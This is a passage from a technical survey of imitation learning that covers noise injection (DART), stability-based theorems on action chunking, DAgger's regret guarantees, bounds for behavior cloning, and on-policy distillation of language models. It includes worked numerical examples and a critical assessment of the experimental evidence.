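$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

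The diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ contains the average squared error in each action dimension, and the other entries show which errors tend to occur together. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$, is the sum of the diagonal. $\alpha$ is the engineers' guess of the total squared error the finished policy will make in one rollout. For example, a policy might have average squared errors of 0.04 in steering and 0.01 in speed, which add up to 5 over 100 steps. If the engineers expect a total of 15 once the policy is driving, they set $\alpha=15$, and the noise has variances of 0.12 in steering and 0.03 in speed.

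Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise brings the expert's distribution of rollouts closer to the learner's, but the proof relies on the distance between the two distributions being infinite without noise and finite with it. That holds for noise of any size, so the proof doesn't show that DART's choice of noise is a good one.

The experiments are better evidence. Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using a trained network as the expert. The hardest, Humanoid, has a 376-dimensional state and a 17-dimensional action. DART matched DAgger's final performance on all four robots. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, mostly because DAgger retrained the policy after every demonstration and DART only after every 25. When DAgger also retrained less often, its performance on Humanoid fell well below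 DART's.

The two methods differed most during data collection. On Humanoid, the disturbed expert earned only 5% less reward than usual, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less. On a physical robot, a drop that large could mean many falls.

Noise of equal size in every direction did badly in the same experiments, and Laskey and colleagues concluded that engineers need to optimize the noise. However, they set its standard deviation to 1 in every action dimension without tuning it, so it may have done badly because of its size rather than because it was equal in every direction.

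DART draws new noise at every step, while a real policy's errors often persist. A learner that always steers slightly left keeps pushing the car the same way, but independent disturbances largely cancel out. Suppose the expert removes a fraction $1-a$ of the error per step. A steady push $d$ then moves the system by $d/(1-a)$, while independent noise with standard deviation $d$ typically moves it by $d/\sqrt{1-a^2}$. In the example above, $a=0.5$ and the steady push moves the system 1.7 times as far. For a car that removes 5% of its error at each of ten steps per second, the factor is 6.2, so independent noise would almost never reach the states that a persistent error leads to. The triangular steering noise avoids this problem. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017), in an article about their project that is also called *DART*, mention future work on noise that better reflects the timing of a robot's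 errors.

### When small errors grow exponentially

The 117-fold growth in the example is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, although it looks worse. Their $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert. When actions are continuous, the learner's action nearly always differs slightly from the expert's, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. The learner's performance then depends on how large the differences are and whether they grow.

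Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, measure this with two quantities. The first is the learner's error on the demonstrations:

$$J_{\text{demo}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat\pi(x_t)-u_t\|^2 .$$

The second compares a rollout of the learner, $(\hat x_t,\hat u_t)$, with a rollout of the expert, $(x^*_t,u^*_t)$, from the same starting state:

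$$J_{\text{traj}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big\{1,\ \|\hat x_t-x^*_t\|^2+\|\hat u_t-u^*_t\|^2\big\}.$$

The learner with a gain of $-0.1$, starting at 0.01, has a $J_{\text{demo}}$ of about 0.00005 and a $J_{\text{traj}}$ of about 6.5 over 50 steps. Errors compound exponentially if $J_{\text{traj}}$ is at least proportional to $C^T J_{\text{demo}}$ for some $C>1$.

Whether this happens depends on stability. Compare two runs of a system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and inputs $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is *exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable* (just "stable" from here on) if there are constants $K\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ such that always

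$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\le K\rho^{t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\|+K\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

In a stable system, the effect of any disturbance fades at a steady rate. The one-number system is stable under the expert's control, with $K=1$ and $\rho=0.5$. Without feedback it is unstable, because differences grow by 20% per step. Zhang and colleagues describe stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

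Their starting point is a pair of lower bounds that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in 2025. Both bounds apply to smooth systems with smooth experts, meaning that responses change gradually, without jumps or kinks. The system is stable while the expert controls it, and the learner sees only undisturbed demonstrations.

- If the system is also stable without feedback, exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that produces a certain kind of policy: a smooth one that looks only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.
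- If the system may be unstable without feedback, exponential growth is unavoidable for every learning method, with no restriction on the policy.

These are worst-case results, so each method fails on at least one system in the family, but not necessarily on a typical robot. Even so, the second bound implies that a general remedy has to change something about the demonstrations, not only the training algorithm or the network.

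### Clean labels on disturbed demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues leave half the demonstrations undisturbed. In the other half, software adds random noise, equally likely in every direction and at most $\sigma$ in size, to each action. The label is always the action the expert intended. They collect all the data in one batch and train by ordinary behavior cloning.

Their main guarantee, Theorem 2, is that

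$$J_{\text{traj}}\lesssim \frac{c\,T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{demo}},$$

where $J_{\text{demo}}$ is now the error on the mixed data and $c$ depends on how stable and smooth the system is. The factor $C^T$ has become $T$. The theorem has four conditions:

- The system is stable under the expert.
- The dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth.
- The learned policy is smooth as well.
- The noise is no larger than a limit set by this smoothness.

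The learner's errors and the noise both enter the system through the actions. So the noise moves the system most in the directions where the learner's errors would grow fastest, and the expert demonstrates more corrections there. Directions that are hard to reach through the actions get little data, but errors in them also remain small. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each action dimension, the covariance of the displacement is approximately $\sigma^2W$, where $W$ is the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix that adds up the lasting effects of all past disturbances. In the one-number example, $W$ is the factor 1.33.

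The undisturbed half of the data has a separate purpose. If the dynamics or the expert's responses are curved, pushes to the left and right don't cancel exactly, and the disturbed runs are on average slightly off the expert's normal path. A learner that sees only disturbed runs may never find out exactly what the expert does on that path. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can leave an error in $J_{\text{traj}}$ of order $\sigma^4$ no matter how well the learner fits its data. Engineers would then have to keep the noise very small. Adding undisturbed demonstrations removes this error, so they can use larger noise. (The proof's guarantee is strongest when actions have many dimensions. In the simplified form in the paper's main text, it is already empty for six dimensions and 12 demonstrations.)

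MuJoCo experiments support most of this. On HalfCheetah, strong noise improved behavior cloning to about the level of DAgger and DART. Setting $\sigma=1$ disturbs each of the six action dimensions by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. At this noise level, policies trained on the intended actions did well, while those trained on the executed actions failed badly. Once there were enough disturbed demonstrations, their exact share hardly mattered.

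On Humanoid, plain noise did better than both DAgger and DART. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DAgger did worse because its early policies produced poor rollouts, and DART because its noise was concentrated in too few directions. Laskey and colleagues had earlier found uniform noise unsafe and DART as good as DAgger. The newer experiments used much smaller noise and included undisturbed demonstrations, which may explain the difference. The newer Humanoid plot has no error bars, so it isn't strong evidence for ranking the three methods.

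### Is repeated interaction unnecessary?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated, adaptive interaction with the expert. Spencer and colleagues had concluded that it does in the worst case, but in that case the learner can reach states that the expert never visits. If the system is smooth and stable and the learner is accurate enough, the learner stays close to the expert's path, and noise added during the demonstrations covers the states around that path.

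Contact breaks the smoothness assumption, as it did for CCIL, so many robot tasks fall outside the theorem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some controllers violate the assumption too, though they expect the results to extend to piecewise smooth systems. They also warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots, and they leave practical methods for disturbing demonstrations to future work.

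They also leave the added benefit of repeated interaction to future work. Their theorem shows that one batch of disturbed demonstrations can be enough to prevent exponential growth in certain systems, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a second batch collected where the trained policy fails. A policy that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle makes a large, consistent error, which small random disturbances around the expert's path are unlikely to reproduce.

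The theorem also assumes that the expert responds to a disturbed state exactly as its policy prescribes. This holds for a program but not for a person, who responds more slowly and less consistently.

### Action chunks as an alternative

If a system is stable without feedback, engineers can keep the demonstrations unchanged and avoid exponential growth in error by training the policy to predict and execute action chunks. The policy then can't make errors worse by responding wrongly during a chunk, although it also can't respond to anything that happens in that time.

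In the system $x'=0.9x+u$, errors fade by 10% per step without any action. The expert uses $u=-0.4x$, which halves the error at every step. If the learner gets the sign wrong and uses $u=0.2x$, observing and acting at every step, the error grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps.

The same learner could instead predict ten actions at a time. Each action in the demonstrations is half the previous one, so we can assume its predictions also halve, giving $0.2x$, $0.1x$, $0.05x$ and so on. The first few push the wrong way, but they soon become negligible, and the system's own stability shrinks the error. The error is 52% of its starting value after ten steps and about 4% after 50.

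Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues generalizes this. If the system is stable without feedback and the executed chunks are long enough, $J_{\text{traj}}$ is at most a constant times $J_{\text{demo}}$, however long the rollout. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. This doesn't contradict the first lower bound, because a policy in the middle of a chunk acts on an old state rather than the current one. The robot must therefore execute long sequences without replanning, not just predict them. The theorem also assumes that the learner's predictions are consistent with some stable system, as the halving sequence is, even if that system isn't the real one. Zhang and colleagues don't show that ordinary training guarantees such consistency.

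Executing actions in chunks does harm when the system is unstable. In the first example, where $x'=1.2x+u$, any disturbance at the start of a ten-step chunk grows 6.2-fold before the policy observes the state again, even if the policy has learned the expert's gain perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, where actions drive the joints directly. It helped on a simulated task of hanging up a tool, where a fast low-level controller moves the robot's hand to positions that the policy chooses. That controller stabilizes the system, much as the target poses did in the chopsticks study.

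### What else chunks might be doing

Action chunks are very common in robot learning, so it matters why they work. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that long chunks mostly make up for a lack of memory, and that stability usually isn't the main reason they work.

Human demonstrators often rely on memory. Suppose a person pauses for ten steps before inserting a part. The last two images don't show whether the pause has lasted two steps or nine, so a policy that receives only those images may keep waiting each time it replans. If it executes a long chunk of actions that includes the end of the pause, it moves on.

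Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including one in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. Their policies saw two images, predicted 15 actions and executed a chunk of between 1 and 15 of them before replanning. With human demonstrations, medium-length chunks succeeded most often. With a scripted expert that needed no memory, policies did best when they replanned after every action or nearly every action. When hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements were added to the scripted expert on the table task, medium-length chunks became best again. This last comparison is the most convincing because it is between two versions of the same script, whereas a human and a script differ in many other ways.

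They then tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the table task. If those errors were the main reason for using chunks, reducing them should have made shorter chunks work better. With only 100 demonstrations from the memory-free expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, which fits the compounding-error explanation. From 200 demonstrations on, more data changed the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of 40 expert corrections to the policy's failures also changed it little. For the expert with hidden pauses, the corrections had no noticeable effect, perhaps because they contained the same pauses.

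Longer memory did improve the results. When trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden pauses, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image policy, which executed six at a time. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate rose from 75% with two images and eight-step chunks to 90% with eight images and two-step chunks. With 20 trials each, that difference could be due to chance.

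Zhang and colleagues had seen chunks help even when the expert was a deterministic program that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the training set was small. The other is that the program succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successful runs may have made the data look as if it depended on memory.

The study is good evidence about common practice, but it isn't a clean test of Theorem 1. All four simulated tasks use displacement or velocity commands, which leave existing position errors unchanged, so errors don't fade during a chunk as the theorem requires. In a gear-insertion task, Zeng and colleagues also added a little noise to the memory-free expert's actions, because perfect insertions would have given the learner too narrow a range of states. That noise may have reduced compounding errors and so made short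 chunks look better. On present evidence, chunks are most useful against compounding errors when demonstrations are few and the system is stable on its own.

### Safety and the strain on demonstrators

Noise injection keeps a competent expert in control but deliberately makes the machine deviate from the expert's commands. Codevilla and colleagues did this in a simulator and with a model truck. On a public road, random steering disturbances would be dangerous for much the same reason as Pomerleau's swerves. Near fragile objects, even a small disturbance can cause damage that the expert cannot undo.

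Codevilla and colleagues also report that driving with strong noise was "quite exhausting", though 12 minutes were enough. Drivers also react late. In their example, the car drifts for about a second before the driver responds. The recording for that second pairs an off-course car with steering that doesn't yet correct it, so a learner that copies the driver exactly would copy the delay too.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who remotely controlled a robot that had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave ten ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time. Success was 79% when the noise had three times the measured error variance and 72% when it had six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the stronger noise was too much for the demonstrators. The 7-point difference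 is too small to be sure that the stronger noise did worse, but the gain over ordinary demonstrations is much clearer.

Noise can also produce failures that are useful for training. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg describe a robot that learned from 50 demonstrations to pull a sheet over a bed. One policy decided where to grasp the sheet, and another decided whether to try again or move to the other side. The grasp rarely failed in ordinary demonstrations, so the second policy had few examples of when to try again. DART added noise to the grasp, mostly along the direction in which the edge of the sheet varied. With unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot trained with DART covered 97% of it, compared with 63% for behavior cloning.

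To inject noise, engineers must be able to change the expert's commands before they reach the machine. They can do this when a person operates a robot remotely or drives a car with electronic steering, but not when a person holds the gripper in their own hand or when the demonstrations have already been recorded.

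## Asking the expert about states the learner visits

Randomly disturbing the expert can miss the states that a policy's own mistakes lead to. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, reaches these states by letting the learner act while the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner visits.

### The algorithm

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
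2. In round $i$, form the mixed policy $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step it takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more rollouts of $T$ steps.
4. Record every visited state with the expert's action for it, $D_i=\{(s,\pi^*(s))\}$, regardless of whose action the system took.
5. Add $D_i$ to $D$ and train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $D$.
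6. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that does best on validation.

Engineers usually set $\beta_1=1$, which makes the first round an ordinary set of demonstrations. After that they can set $\beta_i$ to zero or let it shrink, for example as $\beta_i=0.5^{\,i-1}$. In a 1,000-step rollout, the expert then takes about 500 steps in the second round and about one in the eleventh. Early policies make many mistakes and may reach states that a better policy never would, so some expert help makes the data more useful. Too much would bring back the original problem, because the rollouts would again consist of the expert's states.

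The last policy isn't necessarily the best, so the algorithm's sixth step chooses among the policies by validation. The validation has to use rollouts of the candidate policies, because held-out demonstrations would measure their error on the states the expert visits rather than the ones they reach themselves. Ross and colleagues note that picking one of the $N$ policies at random for each rollout has the same guarantee.

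### Why low regret produces a good policy

Each new policy changes the states on which engineers should test it, so it isn't obvious that the rounds lead anywhere. Ross and colleagues treat the process as *online learning*, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only then sees the data that determine its loss. For simplicity, let the learner take every action, so $\beta_i=0$. The loss of any policy $\pi$ in round $i$ is its error on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ visited:

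$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of the single policy that, in hindsight, does best over all $N$ rounds. The *regret* is how much worse the learner's sequence of policies did:

$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)-\varepsilon_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies the learner can represent. The important term is $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$, the error of a policy on the states that it visits itself. The best of $N$ policies is at least as good as their average, so

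$$\min_i\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)]\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\ =\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

Suppose that after 20 rounds one policy could fit all the collected labels with 2% error, and the regret is 0.5%. Then the 20 policies erred on average on 2.5% of the states they visited, and at least one of them had an error rate of at most 2.5%.

Training on all the data keeps the regret low. If the loss is *strongly convex* (it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola), the newest of $i$ equally large batches changes the best-fitting policy only by order $1/i$. Successive policies therefore differ less and less, and the average regret shrinks roughly as $1/N$. If engineers trained on the newest batch alone, a policy could learn to recover from the left edge of the road but forget how to recover from the right, then do the reverse in the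 next round.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 3.1 of Ross and colleagues applies this argument to DAgger with a shrinking $\beta_i$. If the number of rounds is at least proportional to $T$, up to logarithmic factors, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)]\le\varepsilon_N+O(1/T).$$

Theorem 3.2 turns this into a bound on the total cost. With a number of rounds proportional to $uT$,

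$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $u$ is the recoverability constant, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on.

Both theorems require a bounded, strongly convex loss and a $\beta_i$ that falls at least geometrically. Theorem 3.2 also requires the loss to be at least 1 wherever the learner's action differs from the expert's. The loss is strongly convex for a linear policy trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights, but not for a deep neural network, so the theorems don't cover most later uses of DAgger.

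Neither theorem requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy. If the class is too simple, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds there are. States from bad early rollouts also count towards $\varepsilon_N$, so a policy may have to fit labels for states it will never visit again.

Recoverability matters only for Theorem 3.2, because Theorem 3.1 counts disagreements without asking what they cost.

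The theorems also assume unlimited rollouts in each round. With only a few per round, the number of rounds proven to be enough rises to the order of $T^2$ for the first theorem and $u^2T^2$ for the second. For $T=100$, the first theorem's number is about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments.

### Kart racing, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting

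The first test was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. When policies were trained only on the person's laps, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps were used, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that switches at random among the policies it has trained, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

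In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of every button press. The average stage was 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's policies travelled 2,980 units on average when the expert took no actions after the first round, and 3,030 when it acted a fraction $\beta_i=0.5^{\,i-1}$ of the time in round $i$. Ordinary supervised training did much worse and stopped improving as the data grew. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one. The learned policy got stuck there, and DAgger's rollouts supplied labels for those states. The rollouts sometimes included too many examples of Mario being stuck, which may explain why letting the expert keep some control raised the score slightly.

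In this game, SEARN, a related method that does not aggregate data, was unstable when it replaced its policy completely in each round.

The last task was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter as an input. The correct labels serve as the expert, so queries take no extra work. A policy that ignored the previous letter recognized 82% of characters. Training with the correct previous letter as input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trains with the policy's own prediction of that letter instead, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input. For the same reason, completely replacing the policy caused no problems here.

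### When behavior cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The comparison with $T^2\varepsilon$ makes DAgger look better than it should, since the analysis by Foster and colleagues gives behavior cloning a better bound. Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations, the total reward of a rollout is between 0 and $R$, and the class contains $|\Pi|$ policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

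$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. The result has four conditions:

- The policy class contains the expert's policy.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so that $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $T$. With a separate policy for each step, it does, and the quadratic growth returns.
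- Training minimizes the logarithmic loss, the sum of $\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$ over all recorded states $s$ and actions $a$.

The saving arises because the expert and a deterministic learner, given the same start and the same random events, visit the same states until they first choose different actions. The chance that they disagree at least once is therefore the same whether engineers measure it on the expert's drives or on the learner's. The learner loses at most $R$ on a drive with a disagreement and nothing on the others.

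The older analysis uses the $n$ demonstrations to bound the error rate per step, then multiplies by $T$ twice, once for the number of chances to leave the path and once for the reward lost after leaving it. The first multiplication is unnecessary because the demonstrations also bound the chance of *any* disagreement during a drive. If that chance is 1%, a 100-step drive loses at most 1 unit of reward on average.

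Foster and colleagues show that queries can't improve on this in general. They construct a problem with two states and two actions in which one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 1, and every method, with or without queries, has a shortfall of at least a constant times $T/n$.

The choice of loss matters because training is never perfect. Minimizing the number of mistakes has a similar guarantee if the policy matches every recorded action, but an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step can reduce total reward by $RT\varepsilon$. With the logarithmic loss, an excess of $\varepsilon$ reduces it by only about $R\varepsilon$, but this excess is a sum over the whole rollout. If a network has the same excess at every step, the sum grows with $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

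In some experiments, performance did get worse as the horizon grew. In one, a small language model imitated another of the same design on the task of completing strings of brackets so that each one closes in the right order. It failed more often on longer strings. Foster and colleagues think this happens because the expert needs a more complicated network for longer strings, and the sizes of its weights support that explanation. A longer horizon can therefore make imitation harder in practice, even if the formula has no explicit penalty for it.

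If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$ even if all the other conditions hold, and in the worst case queries don't help. The growth becomes linear again if no single action raises or lowers the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant.

### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that depend on the problem. In one of their examples, the expert draws its first action from a complicated distribution, and a simple rule for the second action corrects any bad first one. Behavior cloning needs many demonstrations because it has to learn that distribution, whereas DAgger's learner can get the first action wrong and learn the rule that corrects it.

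In another example, the expert reports how much worse each action would be than the best one, so the learner can ignore differences between equally good actions. This feedback helps only if the expert gives it for states the learner visits. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) extends the idea and suggests that it would be most useful for a learner much simpler than its expert, but does not test this on language models.

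A learner could also benefit from deliberately visiting informative states. For example, a single visit to one state might reveal which of two possible experts it is copying. DAgger would not visit that state, because neither the expert nor the learner has a reason to go there. Foster and colleagues admit that their examples are somewhat contrived.

They leave open how the methods compare when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. With a fixed error per step, behavior cloning can then fall short of the expert by $RT\varepsilon$, while DAgger's bound is $uT\varepsilon_N$, so the original argument for DAgger still holds where recovery is easy.

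A noisy expert also changes the result. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has to match a clean expert but sees only a corrupted version of it. Without interaction, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially, probably because long demonstrations are rarely free of errors. If each action is wrong 10% of the time, only about 3 in 100,000 demonstrations of 100 steps are error-free, so the data contain almost no examples of the end of a clean run. Interaction lets the learner reach those states itself. Unlike in noise injection, the labels are also corrupted, so the algorithm has to correct them. Sriraman and colleagues prove that it can when it knows the form of the corruption, and in some cases when it doesn't.

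### A controller with better sensors as the expert

Repeated queries are attractive when they are easy to make, such as when the expert is a program. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, used such an expert to teach a one-fifth-scale car to drive fast on a dirt track about 3 metres wide. The expert was a controller that planned two seconds ahead, 50 times a second, using satellite positioning and motion sensors that cost more than $6,000. The learner was a neural network that used a camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than $500 in total.

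The controller computed its preferred steering and throttle while the learner was driving, so the labels took no human effort. Pan and colleagues began with one minute of the controller's driving (3,000 samples). They then ran three DAgger rounds of one minute each, in which the controller took 60%, 36% and 21% of the actions. For comparison, they trained other networks on equal amounts of the controller's driving. The table gives the share of a one-minute test that the car completed before crashing, averaged over three tests, and its average speed.

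| Training samples | Controller's driving only | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% at 4.97 m/s | (starting point) |
| 6,000 | 51% at 6.02 m/s | 100% at 6.02 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% at 5.79 m/s | 100% at 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% at 5.95 m/s | 100% at 6.07 m/s |

The first network completed its tests because it drove slowly. The later ones matched the controller's average speed of 6.05 metres per second, but only those trained with DAgger stayed on the track, which they did in all nine tests.

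Because the controller can label any state, Pan and colleagues could also measure each network's error on the states it visited itself, which engineers normally can't do. This error fell from 0.090 to 0.064 over the three DAgger rounds. For networks trained only on the controller's driving, it stayed between 0.105 and 0.123, even as the data doubled from 6,000 to 12,000 samples.

These results are for one track, and each entry in the table comes from a single trained network. But the contrast is large, and it appeared after only one round, in which the controller still took most of the actions. That round was close to noise injection, except that the noise came from the learner's real errors.

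A person watched each training run and stopped the car by remote control if it was about to crash. Pan and colleagues left the stopped runs out of the data, so the network never saw labels for the moments before a crash. It didn't need them here because it learned to avoid getting that close to a crash, but on a road with other traffic, those moments might be the most important ones to label.

### Language models that learn from their own text

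A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers often use *distillation*, in which they train a smaller model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. Training the student on texts the teacher wrote is behavior cloning. If the student later makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from a line the teacher would hardly ever have written.

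In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration. Let $p$ be the student's probabilities and $q$ the teacher's. In the simplest version, as *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes it, the feedback for token $y_t$ after prompt $x$ and earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ is

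$$A_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student wrote "54" when it gave that token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 5%, $A_t$ is $\log(0.05/0.40)\approx-2.1$, and training makes "54" less likely in that position. The student gets a number like this for every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. The teacher doesn't have to write anything and can evaluate all positions of a finished text in parallel.

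The average of $-A_t$ over the student's choices is the *reverse KL divergence*, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. It penalizes the student for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. DAgger's usual target corresponds to the forward version, $\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, which penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher might write. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) uses this distinction to separate the two methods. A small student that can't copy all of the teacher's styles may do better with the reverse version, because it can concentrate on one. On-policy distillation also normally uses fresh text from the current student instead of a growing dataset, so Ross and colleagues' regret argument doesn't directly apply.

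Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this training with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from the teacher's texts and scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
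| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all three tests with a tenth of the computing time. The report also claims that it broadened what the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of AIME'24 problems it solved rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, whereas reinforcement learning left the share unchanged. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

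This comparison doesn't show how much the student's own states contributed, because reinforcement learning also uses the student's own text. The relevant comparison is with training on more of the teacher's text, which Thinking Machines Lab made, according to an outline of its post in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). A Qwen3 student trained on the teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts scored 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that reaching 70% with the teacher's text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9 if the teacher's first 400,000 answers already existed, and by a factor of up to 30 if they had to be generated. The 2 million is an extrapolation, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

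The teacher's feedback is less dependable than that of the off-road controller, which could compute a sensible plan from wherever the car was. A teacher model was trained mostly on competent text, so when a student produces something strange, it is unlike most of what the teacher was trained on too. If the student has started to repeat itself, the teacher may well predict more repetition. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this as a known failure, along with mismatches in how the two models divide text into tokens, which can penalize correct answers.

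Training can also break down partway. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a case in which an 8-billion-parameter model taught a 0.6-billion-parameter one to solve logic puzzles. The student improved, collapsed, then recovered but remained below its teacher. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had no particular reason to tune the standard one.

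### When the expert sees what the learner cannot

Programs often make good experts because they have information the learner lacks. The Mario planner had access to the game's full internal state, and the off-road controller received the car's exact position and speed. But some of their actions may depend on things the learner can't observe.

Suppose a parked van hides the edge of a crossing, and half the time a pedestrian is behind it. An expert that knows where everyone is brakes fully (an action of 1) if there is a pedestrian and not at all (0) if there isn't. The learner sees the same image $o$ in both cases. With a squared-error loss, its best policy is the expert's average action,

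$$\pi(o)=\mathbb{E}[\pi^*(s)\mid o]=0.5,$$

which is half braking every time. More queries only make this average more precise. In terms of the theorems, no policy that uses the image alone can match the expert, so $\varepsilon_N$ stays above zero however many rounds there are.

Interaction helps a little in this example. Once the half-braking car gets past the van, it can see the pedestrian, and the expert labels that state with full braking. The learner can copy that, if it isn't too late. But a careful driver who can't see behind the van would approach slowly, and the expert never demonstrates this because it doesn't need to.

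The most direct remedy is to give the learner a sensor for the missing quantity. A single camera image shows where the off-road car is on its track but not how fast it is moving. Pan and colleagues trained one network with wheel speeds and one without, and the network with wheel speeds had a lower error for every amount of data. That network didn't need satellite positioning, because an image of a familiar track contains much the same information.

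Developers of language models now create the same imbalance on purpose. In *self-distillation*, teacher and student can be the same model, except that the teacher also sees the correct answer $y^*$. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) writes the two distributions for the next token as

$$p_S(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\quad\text{and}\quad p_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n}),$$

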